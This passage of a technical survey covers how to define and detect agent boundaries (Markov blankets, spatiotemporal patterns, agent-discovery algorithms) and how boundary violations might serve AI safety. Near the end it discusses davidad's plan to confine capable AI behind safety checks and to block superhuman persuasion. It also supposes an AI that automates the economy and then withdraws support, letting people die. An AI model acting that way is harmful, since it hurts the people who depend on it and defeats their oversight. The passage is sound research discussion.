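. . . . . # .
```

In 17 steps, the upper glider will have the shape and position that the lower glider has now. The first 16 steps move it four cells down and four to the right, and the last one changes its shape. The lower glider will have moved on by then, so the two don't collide.

Suppose $f$ is meant to follow a glider that starts in the upper position. If the glider starts there now, $f$ must return the state of the upper glider. If it started there 17 steps ago, it is now the lower glider, and $f$ must return the lower glider's state. The grid is the same in both cases, so $f$ would need two values for a single input.

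A rule such as "take the glider furthest back" would force a single answer, but it would switch to a different glider if a collision later produced one behind the first. The present grid doesn't contain enough information to tell which glider is which.

The argument is a problem for Critch's definition, because its factors are also functions of the world's state at a single moment. It is less of a problem for Wentworth's general blankets, because a random variable can depend on the whole history of the grid, and that history determines which glider began where.

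Biehl also objects that the factorization should appear and disappear with the glider. A fixed function $f$ has to return a glider state even when the grid is empty. We could add an extra value meaning "no glider", but the machine would then have to exist before the glider did, and some input from the rest of the grid would have to switch it on. Growth and replication are also difficult to represent, since a growing system determines more and more of the grid's state and a replicating system has to become two.

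Biehl sees promise in categorical systems theory, which describes how small systems make up larger ones. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures combine. Some versions let the connections between systems change over time, which might make it possible to describe agents that move. The Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) likewise calls one such theory a natural way to talk about boundaries. Biehl adds that further research is needed on how agents appear, disappear, grow and replicate.

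### Boundaries that organisms keep replacing

A fixed set of variables can stop matching an organism's boundary even if the organism doesn't move. Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, objects that organisms continually destroy and rebuild their own boundaries. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* replaces its entire cell membrane in roughly four to ten minutes. If the variables in a blanket are the states of particular molecules, those molecules will disperse long before the cell dies, and the blanket will no longer mark the cell's boundary.

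Nave therefore considers a cell more like the candle flame, which Friston says has no blanket, than like the two pendulum clocks. The beam connecting the clocks is still there if they stop, but a cell's membrane and enzymes break down if its activity stops, because that activity keeps renewing them.

Someone could answer that the blanket is the membrane, whichever molecules form it. This applies Wentworth's reply to molecules instead of places. Nave accepts that a blanket of this kind might be a real feature of the world, but asks how we can identify the membrane while its material keeps changing. We would have to identify it before we could test whether it screens anything off, and it is then unclear what the Markov blanket adds. That seems too harsh, because a test of independence could still show that a membrane we have already identified leaks, even though it wouldn't find the membrane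 for us.

In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, the philosopher Andy Clark holds that living agents have neither a unique Markov blanket nor a stationary one. He does not think this undermines the idea of a Markov blanket, and he takes it as support for the view that minds can extend beyond the body. If an agent can have more than one blanket, a theory of blankets also needs a rule for when two different blankets belong to the same agent. Some detection algorithms, such as Beck and Ramstead's, let a blanket's membership change over time.

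### Entities as patterns in a single history

Biehl had worked on these problems well before the workshop. In *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2016) imagine a simulation of the entire biosphere and ask how to find a bacterium in it. Metabolism makes this difficult if the simulation tracks particles, because particles that belong to the bacterium now will later be floating outside it. If the simulation tracks the contents of each point in space, the difficulty is that the bacterium moves.

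Choosing a new set of variables at each time step can solve both problems, but it leaves another, which Biehl, Ikegami and Polani called counterfactual variation. An agent might walk left in one possible history and right in another. Measures such as mutual information average over all possible histories, so they give one set of variables for each time step, whatever the agent does. They concluded that no fixed division of the nodes can work, which is essentially the argument Eisenstat had made seven years earlier. They thought that Friston's method for the primordial soup could handle this, because it recalculates which particles are interacting. They were less sure about models based on places, where each point always has the same neighbours.

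They instead define entities as spatiotemporal patterns. A spatiotemporal pattern is a set of variables with a particular value for each. "Robot in the middle cell at time 0 and in the left cell at time 1" is one pattern, and replacing "left" with "right" gives another. Each of these patterns occurs in some histories and not in others, and each contains only cells that the robot occupies. Patterns can also begin, spread and end partway through a history. Biehl's thesis treats cell division as a single entity that becomes two separate patterns in space, but leaves birth, death, growth and replication to future work.

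Most patterns aren't entities, so we need a way to select the ones that are. Biehl's proposal is that every part of an entity should make every other part more probable. Half a soap bubble lasts only a fraction of a second, so seeing one half makes the other half very likely. A monkey's leg hardly affects the probability of a nearby piece of tree trunk. For a pattern $x$, the measure is

$$\iota(x)=\min_{\pi}\;\log_2\frac{p(x)}{\prod_{b\in\pi}p(x_b)},$$

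where $\pi$ runs over all the ways of dividing the pattern into two or more parts $x_b$. The pattern counts as an entity if $\iota(x)$ is positive, which means that it is more probable than it would be if its parts were independent, however we divide it.

We can apply this measure to the robot at the junction. Suppose the robot is in the middle cell at time 0 with probability 1/2 and is otherwise away for repairs, and that the lamp is independent of whether the robot is there. The pattern "middle, then left" has probability 1/4. Its two parts have probabilities 1/2 and 1/4, so $\iota=\log_2 2=1$ bit, and the pattern is an entity. "Middle, then right" also has $\iota=1$ bit. "Robot in the middle cell, then an empty left cell" has $\iota\approx-0.58$ bits, so it isn't an entity. The measure therefore identifies the robot as an entity whichever way it turns, without including any empty floor.

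The measure also has two drawbacks. If we add the red lamp to "middle, then left", the larger pattern also scores 1 bit, because the lamp helps to predict where the robot goes. The measure therefore doesn't separate the robot from the signal it responds to, which a boundary should do. And if the robot is certain to start in the middle cell, "middle, then left" scores zero and is no longer an entity, although nothing about the robot has changed.

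Biehl, Ikegami and Polani tested the idea on a Game of Life grid of 4 × 4 cells with opposite edges joined. They looked at three consecutive time steps and calculated the score only for the division of each pattern into single cells. A positive score for this division is necessary, but not sufficient, for a positive $\iota$. An empty grid scored 4.9, and the highest-scoring pattern covering the whole grid scored 85.4. They then took a history with a moving pattern and searched for the best choice of 14 cells at each step. The best choice scored 54.4, and the chosen cells changed from step to step. When they moved the starting state down by one cell, the original choice scored 39.8, but moving the chosen cells down by one as well brought the score back to 54.4.

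The return to 54.4 was guaranteed, because the grid looks the same from every cell and they gave all starting states equal probability. The drop to 39.8 is more informative, since it shows that a fixed set of cells does worse when the pattern is somewhere else. But the grid is too small to reveal much about gliders, and the calculation soon becomes impractical on larger grids. They call their results inconclusive for the kinds of structure relevant to agents.

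Patterns also offer a way to recover the inputs and outputs that Demski found missing. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) defines an entity as acting at a given time if some other possible entity could occupy the same variables in the same surroundings and then differ at the next step, so that no one could predict from the surroundings which of the two will happen. The robot's turn is an action if a hidden memory bit determines it, but not if the robot has no memory and always follows the lamp, because the same surroundings then always produce the same turn.

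Perceptions are defined by the opposite comparison, which holds the entity's past fixed and groups its possible surroundings by how they affect the probabilities of what it does next. Each group is one perception, so for the robot that obeys the lamp, red and green are different perceptions. Biehl and Polani prove that this definition agrees with the usual one when the agent is a fixed set of variables. An entity can therefore have inputs and outputs without a fixed boundary, but someone must first choose which patterns count as entities.

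The definition of action is also so broad that it includes a robot turning at random. Biehl and Polani rely on the choice of entities, or a future definition of goals, to exclude such cases. The definition of perception gives a unique answer only if two different entities with the same past never occur in the same history. Biehl's thesis shows that the entities selected by $\iota$ can violate this condition, so the best-developed way of choosing entities isn't yet compatible with the definition of perception.

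## Algorithms that search for boundaries in data

Most of the definitions so far require someone to propose a boundary before it can be checked. An algorithm has to find the boundary in measurements, and there are usually too many candidates to check one by one. If each of 20 variables can belong to the inside, the boundary or the environment, there are $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, ways to sort them. If variables can also move between these groups over time, there are that many possibilities at every time step. Beck and Ramstead note that finding Markov blankets is NP-hard even when the blankets are static, so no known method is fast in every case.

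The existing algorithms avoid this search by assuming something extra, and their assumptions largely determine what they find.

### Labels that change over time

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm, dynamic Markov blanket detection, takes measurements of many small elements over time, such as the temperature at each point along a fuse. It fits a model in which a few hidden variables summarise the environment ($s$), the boundary ($b$) and the inside ($z$). Apart from a constant and some noise, their next values are

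$$\begin{pmatrix}s'\\b'\\z'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}A_{ss}&A_{sb}&0\\A_{bs}&A_{bb}&A_{bz}\\0&A_{zb}&A_{zz}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}s\\b\\z\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two zeros rule out direct influence between the environment and the inside.

Each element also has a label at each time step, which determines which hidden variable its measurements depend on. If an element is labeled "inside", for example, its measurements depend only on $z$. An element's label can change, but it can't switch between inside and environment without first becoming part of the boundary. Because labels can change, they can follow a flame as it travels along a fuse, even though the pieces of fuse stay where they are.

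The algorithm fits the model using variational expectation maximization. It estimates the labels from its current estimate of the hidden variables, re-estimates the hidden variables from the labels, adjusts the matrix and the other parameters, and repeats. These steps aim to increase the negative of the variational free energy, a score that rises as the fit improves and includes a penalty for needless complexity. The penalty matters because nearly every patch of a system has a blanket of some kind, so Beck and Ramstead look for the labels that give the simplest description of the whole system. They ran the algorithm at least ten times on each of four simulated systems and kept the fit with the highest score.

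| System | Data | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle | Five hanging balls, with up to three pulled aside at the start | The object is whichever balls are moving |
| Burning fuse | 200 flames, measured at 200 points and 800 times | The object is the flame, with a boundary in front of it and behind it |
| Lorenz attractor | One point moving chaotically between two lobes | The point is "object" near one lobe, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between |
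| Simulated cell | Particles that gather into a nucleus and a membrane | There are five objects, including two kinds of membrane and two kinds of nucleus |

The fuse is the most convincing case. The labels follow the flame as it moves, and when one flame goes out at about time 120, the object label disappears. Friston said that a candle flame has no blanket, but this model at least represents something similar. The model's hidden variables are harder to interpret. The object's variable tracks the heat released, while the environment's variable tracks the position of the flame. Some runs instead labeled the burned part of the fuse as the object, but those runs scored lower.

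Newton's cradle is the only test with a baseline. An older method, which finds a fixed blanket from the forces between the balls, always picked an object centred on the middle ball, however many balls were swinging. The new algorithm did better, but it found two different boundaries. In its most common solution, balls belong to the boundary only during a collision, so most of the time the boundary contains no balls. In the next most common solution, the stationary balls are the boundary, a ball swinging on one side is the object, and a ball swinging on the other side is the environment. Beck and Ramstead point out that people also see the toy in both ways.

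In the other two tests, the labels correspond only loosely to a boundary. The Lorenz system has only one element, so nothing is outside the object while the object is present, and the labels describe stages of a motion. In the simulated cell, the membrane gets a new object label when it grows structures like flagella, though a biologist would call it the same membrane changing shape. The algorithm can therefore follow an object through space but treat it as a new object when it grows, which was one of Biehl's worries about gliders.

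None of the four tests has a correct answer to compare the labels with, so Beck and Ramstead judge them by whether they agree with human intuition. The algorithm also doesn't test whether the inside and the environment are independent given the boundary. The zeros in the matrix are part of the model, so the algorithm will divide a system into three parts even if the inside and the environment influence each other directly. Even when the model is right, the boundary variable can respond to both sides, so there may be no path blanket.

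Beck and Ramstead warn against using the fitted models for prediction. The models are linear, so they treat any nonlinear behaviour as noise, and the probabilities of the different labels drift towards equality as soon as the data stop.

*Design, Cups, and Blankets* extends the algorithm by adding a designer's requirements to the score. Each requirement has a target $\tau$, a tolerance $\epsilon$ and a weight $w$. If the model predicts a value $\phi$ for the boundary, the penalty is

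$$w\,\max(0,\;|\phi-\tau|-\epsilon).$$

When the data are weak, the requirements largely determine which boundary the algorithm selects, and when the data are completely uninformative, the requirements alone determine it. This is useful for someone designing a cup, but a similar effect is a risk when using the original algorithm on noisy data, because its preference for simple descriptions can determine the boundary instead of the data.

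### Clusters that pass a blanket test

Another method, unsupervised agent discovery, does test for independence. It starts from a table of numbers recorded over time, with nothing to indicate which columns belong to an agent, and works as follows:

1. Discard the variables that hardly change.
2. Group the rest into $N$ clusters, so that variables with high mutual information end up together.
3. Test whether each cluster has a Markov blanket, allowing a leak of up to $\varepsilon$ bits.
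4. If the test fails, reduce $N$ and go back to step 2.
5. Sort the variables of each cluster into internal, sensory and active states, and count everything else as external.

The test in step 3 concerns the next states of the inside and the outside, given the current state of the cluster:

$$I(\mu_{t+1};\eta_{t+1}\mid \mu_t,s_t,a_t)\le\varepsilon.$$

Tests on simulated controllers in a shared environment showed that the method quickly merges agents into one if they share resources or otherwise interact. This follows from step 4, since interaction makes the clusters dependent, and the only remedy for a failed test is to use fewer clusters. The method also tends to misclassify variables that rarely change, so the simulated agents had to be redesigned to change state more often. Real agents may change state too rarely for the method, as when a fire alarm stays silent for the whole recording.

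The method makes a different error with solar panels. If several separate panels respond to sunlight in the same way, it puts them into one cluster, which then passes the blanket test as a single agent. Suppose sunlight is present or absent with equal probability, and each of two panels copies it with probability 0.9. The panels agree with probability 0.82, so they share about 0.32 bits of information. If both copy it perfectly, they share one bit, the most that two yes-or-no parts of a single device could share. Once we know whether the sun is shining, one panel's state gives no further information about the other's, but step 2 groups variables without conditioning on anything else.

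One could defend the result, since a recording in which two panels always do the same thing isn't enough to distinguish them from one panel with two parts, although anyone could tell them apart by covering one of them.

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is also hard to choose. In the earlier example of a memory bit that bypasses the passive boundary one time in ten, infiltration was 0.052 bits. An algorithm would ignore this leak with a tolerance of 0.1 but not with 0.01, so the smaller tolerance could lead it to merge the robot with its surroundings.

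A limited recording can produce apparent leaks of the same size. Suppose a boundary consists of ten yes-or-no variables, with all 1,024 combinations equally likely, and two fair bits, one on each side of it, are completely independent. If we estimate their conditional mutual information by counting cases in 10,000 observations, we should expect about 0.1 bits, nearly twice the real leak in the example. Each extra boundary variable roughly doubles the number of observations we need.

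Pearson's study of chemical spots shows how to guard against this. Pearson first ran the independence test on 48 artificial data sets in which the inside and the outside were independent given the boundary. The test wrongly reported dependence in about 6% of them, close to the intended 5%. Pearson also found the spots without using blankets, by marking regions with a high level of activator and separating those that touched. The flows across the edge made a poor boundary, but Pearson kept them as the main test because switching to whichever variables looked best would have fitted the boundary to the data. A search algorithm does this switching automatically, so the boundary it selects should be tested again on data that was not used in the search.

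### Causal blankets

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, take the division into two parts as given and construct the boundary between them. Let $X$ be the robot and $Y$ the warehouse. Two possible histories of the robot, $x$ and $x'$, are equivalent if they always lead to the same prediction about the warehouse's next state, whatever the warehouse's own history $y$ has been:

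$$p(y_{t+1}\mid x,y)=p(y_{t+1}\mid x',y)\quad\text{for all } y \text{ and } y_{t+1}.$$

The active part of the boundary, $A$, records only which group of equivalent histories the robot is in. The same procedure with the roles reversed gives the sensory part, $S$. The pair $\{S,A\}$ is the causal blanket.

Suppose the robot keeps a log of everything it has sensed, but affects the next state of the warehouse only through its latest wheel command, left or right. Its histories then fall into two groups, so $A$ is a single bit and the log remains internal. Old memories that do not affect current behaviour therefore do not prevent a causal blanket, although they usually prevent a steady-state blanket.

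Rosas and colleagues prove that every pair of processes has a causal blanket, which is unique apart from the names of its states. The proof doesn't require a steady state, or that the present contain everything relevant about the past. But this means that even a division that groups half of the robot with a shelf has a causal blanket. The method finds a boundary for any division we propose, so we still need another way to choose the division.

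To compare divisions, Rosas and colleagues suggest measuring how much the next states of the two parts depend on each other once both histories are known:

$$I(X_{t+1};Y_{t+1}\mid \text{history of }X,\ \text{history of }Y).$$

This measure captures the dependence that the causal blanket leaves out, including the shared noise that Critch's infiltration and exfiltration don't measure. When it is zero at every step, the histories of the two parts are independent given the history of the causal blanket. But a low value isn't enough to identify an agent, because the measure would also be zero for two rocks on different continents.

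The paper contains proofs and no experiments on data. The construction would be difficult to apply directly because there are so many possible histories. If each part has one bit per time step, each has about a million possible 20-step histories, and there are about a trillion pairs of histories.

The active part of a causal blanket can include variables that have no effect on the environment. Suppose a hidden timer randomly switches the robot's light on or off, then opens or closes the warehouse door one step later to match. The light belongs to the active part because it predicts the door perfectly, but switching it by hand wouldn't move the door. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their blankets support conclusions about interventions only when we observe the whole system.

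### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) relies on interventions from the start. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right ($D$), but the floor is icy, so its new position ($X$) matches its choice with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility ($U$) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. An experimenter can change how icy the floor is or where the cheese usually is, and give the mouse time to learn about the change.

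| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

In the first case, the mouse should choose right. After either change it should choose left, and it will if it has learned about the change. A wind-up toy that always heads right behaves like the mouse in the first case, but it still heads right in the other two.

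To turn this idea into an algorithm, Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with another, called its mechanism, which determines how the first depends on its causes. The mechanism of $D$ is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism of $X$ is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism of $U$ is the distribution of the cheese. The algorithm changes one variable while holding all but one of the others fixed. If that one responds, the algorithm draws an arrow to it from the variable that was changed. In the mouse example, the decision rule has arrows from both the slipperiness of the ice and the cheese distribution.

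The next step separates the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to care about the ice, and the arrow from the ice disappears. The arrow from the cheese distribution remains because it doesn't depend on any further effect of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues call such an arrow terminal, provided that it would vanish if the mouse's choice had no effects. A second algorithm labels the variable where a terminal arrow ends as a decision and the variable where it starts as a utility. It then assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

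This test excludes rocks, which satisfy the formal part of Critch's definition. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. The test also excludes a thermostat, which would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers does count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. By the same reasoning, a policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, but the process that trained it is.

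The algorithms return decisions and goals, so they only partly show where an agent ends. A decision resembles Critch's active boundary, and the variables that inform it resemble the passive boundary. But nothing in the mouse's graph represents its skin or its stomach.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct agents under several assumptions. These include that every agent responds optimally to every intervention, and that experimenters can make each variable depend on its causes in any way they like.

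The procedure was applied to several examples on paper. In a chain of three variables with no decisions, it correctly finds no agents. In a learning system where an "actor" chooses actions by following the advice of a "critic", which tries to predict rewards, it finds two agents. It fails when a human and a robot share the same utility, because it assigns all their decisions to one agent. It also misses an agent that can affect its own utility only by changing how another agent behaves.

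The number of experiments is a serious limitation. With $n$ yes-or-no variables, the basic procedure needs up to $n\,2^{n-1}$ different interventions, which is 192 for six variables and more than ten million for 20. Faster procedures exist, but after a mechanism is changed, the mouse still has to play many rounds before its behaviour settles, and measuring its new decision rule exactly would take infinitely many. Kenton and colleagues suggest that their approach suits software simulations, where experiments are easy to run.

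### Choosing variables and measuring agency

A deeper objection is that the researcher's choice of variables largely determines the result. If the researcher leaves out the variable for whether the mouse gets the cheese, the algorithm labels the mouse's position as its goal. If the researcher leaves out the mouse's choice, the algorithm labels an effect of that choice as the decision. Kenton and colleagues accept that their labels make sense only relative to the chosen variables.

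In a world like Minecraft, a researcher might use one variable for the contents of each location. None of these variables is an agent, because agents move around, so someone must first supply variables like "the mouse's choice". A researcher would be unlikely to think of that variable without already suspecting that the mouse was making choices. The experimenter also needs a way to set such a variable without disturbing everything else, and moving the robot in the circular aisle raised the same difficulty.

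The same objection applies to the division into variables and mechanisms. For example, a language model with fixed weights might control a character in a simulated world. When someone lowers the gravity, the model infers the change and moves the character differently. If the researcher defines the model's decision rule as the complete function from everything it has observed to its next action, the rule hasn't changed, so the model isn't an agent. If the rule is instead defined as the way the model currently moves the character, it has changed, and the model is an agent. The same experiment can therefore give either result, depending on what the researcher calls a mechanism.

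In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) list this manual labelling as a limitation of *Discovering Agents*. They also object that the method only separates agents from non-agents, so a decision rule that responds very slightly to a change gets the same label as one that responds perfectly.

Their alternative is a score that measures how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal. Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. For each level of success at getting cheese, MacDermott and colleagues construct a model mouse that is as random as possible while still achieving that level. They take the model that best predicts the real mouse, which in this case also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and compare it with a coin flip:

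$$(0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2)-\ln\tfrac12\approx-0.50+0.69=0.19.$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A system also scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect.

The score provides the missing degrees, but it has some odd features. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's position predicts the mouse's behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. The maximum score also rises with the number of choices, which makes it hard to compare a mouse that makes one decision with a robot that makes a thousand.

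A more serious problem is that the score depends on what a system does, not on what it would do if the world changed. In the icy floor example, the mouse can't see the cheese and going right is the better choice. The wind-up toy always goes right, so it gets the maximum score of 0.69 without having any goal. To detect this, someone has to move the cheese and see that the toy still goes right.

### Observation and intervention

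Observation can reveal which variables depend on each other and whether one variable's past helps to predict another's future, which is often enough to suggest a boundary. But a recording may leave out a common cause, such as the hidden timer, and it can't show how a system would behave in circumstances that never arose. For example, the toy and the mouse produce the same recording as long as the cheese and the ice stay as they are.

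An intervention can settle these cases. If we cover one solar panel and the other keeps working, they are separate devices. But we need to know what to intervene on and be able to do it, which is difficult with a company or another person's brain. We could use clustering to find candidates and interventions to test them. None of the methods above does this, and Kenton and colleagues leave the discovery of agents from observation alone to future work.

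A third source of evidence is knowledge of how other agents behave. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, used it in an experiment on a 15 × 15 grid. They trained one program to collect food and another to reach the lower-left edge. An observer program then watched the edge-seeking program and a decoy that moved at random. The observer started with the food collector's network and adjusted it to predict each new scene, assuming that some agent had chosen an action. A penalty kept the adjusted network from differing too much from the original.

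Kuhn and colleagues then had the observer play the edge game itself. After 35 episodes, its average performance over five runs was far better than a random walk and close to that of the program it had watched. They conclude that the observer had implicitly distinguished the agent from the decoy, since copying the decoy would have produced a random walk.

The result is promising, but the task was easy in two respects. The decoy was unpredictable, so the observer only had to favour the more predictable of two moving objects. A decoy that always moved right would have been a harder test. The programs also appeared on the grid as ready-made markers, so the observer never had to work out where an agent's body ended.

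## Boundary violations, consent and the 2024 workshops

Knowing where a boundary lies isn't enough to determine which crossings are wrong. A surgeon's scalpel and an attacker's knife both go through skin, and measuring what gets through the skin won't distinguish them. Using boundaries in ethics or AI safety therefore also requires a definition of a boundary violation.

### Crossings that a system allows

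Critch gives the example of two single-celled organisms, paramecia named Alex and Bailey. Alex's decision rule sometimes opens Alex's boundary to exchange DNA with Bailey. If Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule working, and that rule opens Bailey's boundary too, Critch counts the exchange as a boundary crossing but not a violation.

Infiltration, Critch's measure of the information that bypasses the passive boundary on its way in, doesn't capture the difference between allowed and forced entry. Suppose Bailey carries one random bit of DNA, $V$, and at each step Alex offers a fresh random bit, $E$. Bailey's active boundary, $A$, opens a pore at random in one step out of a hundred. $E$ replaces $V$ while the pore is open, and $V$ stays the same otherwise. Infiltration then averages 0.01 bits per step. Now suppose the pore stays closed, and the foreign bit forces its way in at random in one step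 out of a hundred. Infiltration is then about 0.005 bits per step. The forced entry gets the lower score because nothing in Bailey's state shows when it will happen, so even an observer who knows $E$ can't be sure what $V$ will be next.

We could try to repair this by requiring that the outside has no direct effect on the viscera while the pore is closed, and no direct effect on whether the pore opens:

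$$I(V';E\mid V,P,A=\text{closed})=0,\qquad I(A';E\mid V,A,P)=0.$$

The exchange with Alex meets both conditions, and the forced entry fails the first. Unfortunately, a viral infection can also meet both. Chris Lakin, who helped organise both 2024 workshops, wrote *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024). A commenter on it points out that cells generally let viruses in, so viruses don't have to break through the membrane. The virus sends the right signal through the passive boundary, and the cell then admits it by following its own rule. The commenter asks how, without mentioning preferences, we can distinguish this from taking in nutrients.

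Critch's wording suggests judging a crossing by whether the agent's decision rule keeps working afterwards. A cell's decision rule keeps working after the cell absorbs sugar, but soon stops working after a virus gets in. The test sorts these two cases correctly, but it ignores permission. It would not count vaccinating someone against their will as a violation, because their decision rule still works afterwards, but it would count euthanasia that a person had chosen, because their decision rule stops working.

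### The conjecture that boundaries make good norms

Critch conjectures that when living systems form colonies, even in fairly arbitrary ways, they tend to develop standard protocols for respecting each other's boundaries. Critch calls boundaries a possible "Schelling" concept, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without talking by picking the option that stands out. Mutual information and causation mean the same thing to very different observers, so a norm stated in those terms should be easier to agree on than one based on a single species' tastes.

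One of Critch's examples is the Belmont Report, the American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, which requires respect for autonomy. Critch sees science as a kind of superhuman intelligence that has learned how to treat individuals. Critch's 2023 essay *Acausal normalcy*, quoted in Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), extends the idea to agents that never interact and can only reason about one another. Critch guesses that respect for boundaries would be normal among them too.

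Critch calls the conjecture speculative but thinks there is a theorem to be found, though nobody has proved one. A norm can be easy to state without giving the stronger party a reason to follow it, and parasites depend on finding other organisms' boundaries and getting past them.

Thomas Cederborg, who has written several criticisms of membranes as protection, objects to a related hope of Critch's, that everyone might accept boundaries as the fallback when bargaining fails. Two fanatics might each believe that the other is a heretic whom any powerful AI has a duty to punish as severely as possible. Neither would accept a fallback that leaves the other in peace. Two such people among billions are enough to prevent unanimous agreement, though a norm that most people endorse and enforce would still be possible.

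### A list of things an AI must not do

David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, wanted to use boundaries for a more practical purpose. In 2022 he proposed the Open Agency Architecture, which would confine very capable AI systems and use only those of their plans that pass a mathematical safety check. The check needs a list of forbidden outcomes. Dalrymple's "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" is that people can write such a list in terms they understand, that avoiding everything on it is feasible, and that doing so would make human survival very likely. According to Lakin's compilation, progress on boundaries was a large part of why he was optimistic.

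A list of boundary violations is attractive because it is much shorter than a full account of human values, but it leaves a lot out. According to a 2023 explanation of the plan, the system probably couldn't be used to stop people dying of cancer, because a tumour grows inside a person's Markov blanket. It could still protect people from violence and pandemics.

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and Dalrymple 2024), a dialogue from shortly before the first workshop, Dalrymple said he wanted to formalise three injunctions taken from the philosopher Garrett Cullity. These were injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. An AI that can predict people in detail might exclude them from cooperation by treating them as part of its environment, like the computer-controlled characters in a game.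 Dalrymple suggested using boundaries to pick out the humans in the AI's model, then defining a cooperative game in which they count as players.

He had defined a violation a few days earlier, in a reply to a comment on Lakin's post. The definition compares two models of the world, which divide it into the same factors. One allows no direct influence across the boundary, and the other allows any. Let $L_{\text{boundary}}$ and $L_{\text{free}}$ be their prediction errors. An action pierces the boundary if it widens the gap between them:

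$$\big(L_{\text{boundary}}-L_{\text{free}}\big)_{\text{with the action}}>\big(L_{\text{boundary}}-L_{\text{free}}\big)_{\text{without it}}.$$

Subtracting $L_{\text{free}}$ means that people don't count as pierced merely because they are hard to predict. If we measure error with the KL divergence and fit both models as well as possible, the gap at each step is the sum of infiltration, exfiltration and the noise that inside and outside share. The new element is the comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Dalrymple applied the definition to seven cases that a commenter had proposed:

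| Case | Does it pierce the boundary? | Dalrymple's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Speech arrives through the usual senses |
| Destroying all of someone's food sources | Almost surely not | Safety needs separate goals, such as supplying food and water |
| Keeping a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | An omission has no counterfactual impact |
| Enclosing an occupied house in concrete | Probably | People can normally walk to nearby streets |
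| Giving someone free food they would have bought | Probably not | They can still refuse it |
| Offering a bad trade to someone swayed by another person's advertisement | Definitely not | The person offering the trade didn't corrupt their judgement |
| Showing them the advertisement | Maybe | It depends on whether the advertisement is within the normal range |

The verdicts on food and concrete are hard to reconcile. Neither action touches the body, and a starving person's behavior is as far from typical as a prisoner's. The concrete case also shows that Dalrymple's boundary model describes how people usually live. He accepts that if someone is already effectively a prisoner, adding more concrete causes no further error and so no violation. The definition therefore protects people's normal circumstances and does little for people whose circumstances are already bad.

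Another commenter asked whether the verdict on the cure still holds when the disease is about to violate the patient's boundary. It does if the rule is "don't violate boundaries", but not if the goal is to minimize violations. Lakin had considered that goal in 2023, after a commenter raised the example of killing Hitler in 1940, but disliked how close it came to utilitarianism.

Dalrymple himself called persuasion a weak point. Ordinary advertising already does harm through channels that the model treats as normal, and a superhuman persuader could do far more. He suggested stopping autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all, by having human-level AIs reject any proposed action they could interpret as a meaningful message. He also suggested adding a separate test for deception, but this would require modelling people's mental states as beliefs about the world, which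 he considered not entirely accurate.

### The surgeon and the missing protocol

Dalrymple's standard example of consent is surgery. A patient may agree to let a surgeon cut out a tumour, but an AI that defended boundaries without exception would stop the operation, and the patient couldn't override it. Dalrymple therefore wanted "boundary protocols" to specify when exceptions apply. He attributed the idea to Critch and thought it would be strictly better than his own version if it worked, but he didn't see how to fill in the mathematics. Nobody has yet formalised a boundary protocol.

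The two conditions on Bailey's pore show how much is missing from the formal definitions. A patient under general anaesthetic can't open or close anything, so permission has to carry over from an earlier state. Permission to remove a tumour also doesn't cover removing a kidney, and permission given to the surgeon doesn't extend to a passer-by. Critch's decision rule takes the system's current state and returns probabilities for its next one. A protocol would have to take a history of agreements and return the set of crossings they permit. It would also have to reject agreements obtained by trickery, or it would permit the virus to enter.

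Consent doesn't resolve every case either. The commenter who mentioned Hitler also described an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining it. People would die without anyone having crossed their boundaries. Lakin replied that if the AI had promised its support, withdrawing it would be theft, because someone who makes a promise gives away a piece of themselves. This correctly treats the withdrawal as a violation, but it extends the boundary to cover promises, which aren't part of anyone's body, and it doesn't protect people if the AI never promised anything.

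### Boundaries that someone has to choose

Evan Miyazono, who founded the AI safety organisation Atlas Computing and co-organised the workshops, pointed out in a comment on the dialogue that some boundaries must be chosen from several candidates. We have so far assumed that each person has one obvious boundary, but property lines and the powers of a town vary with local law and custom. Miyazono saw an advantage in this, since engineers could build systems to respect the boundaries that the law already protects.

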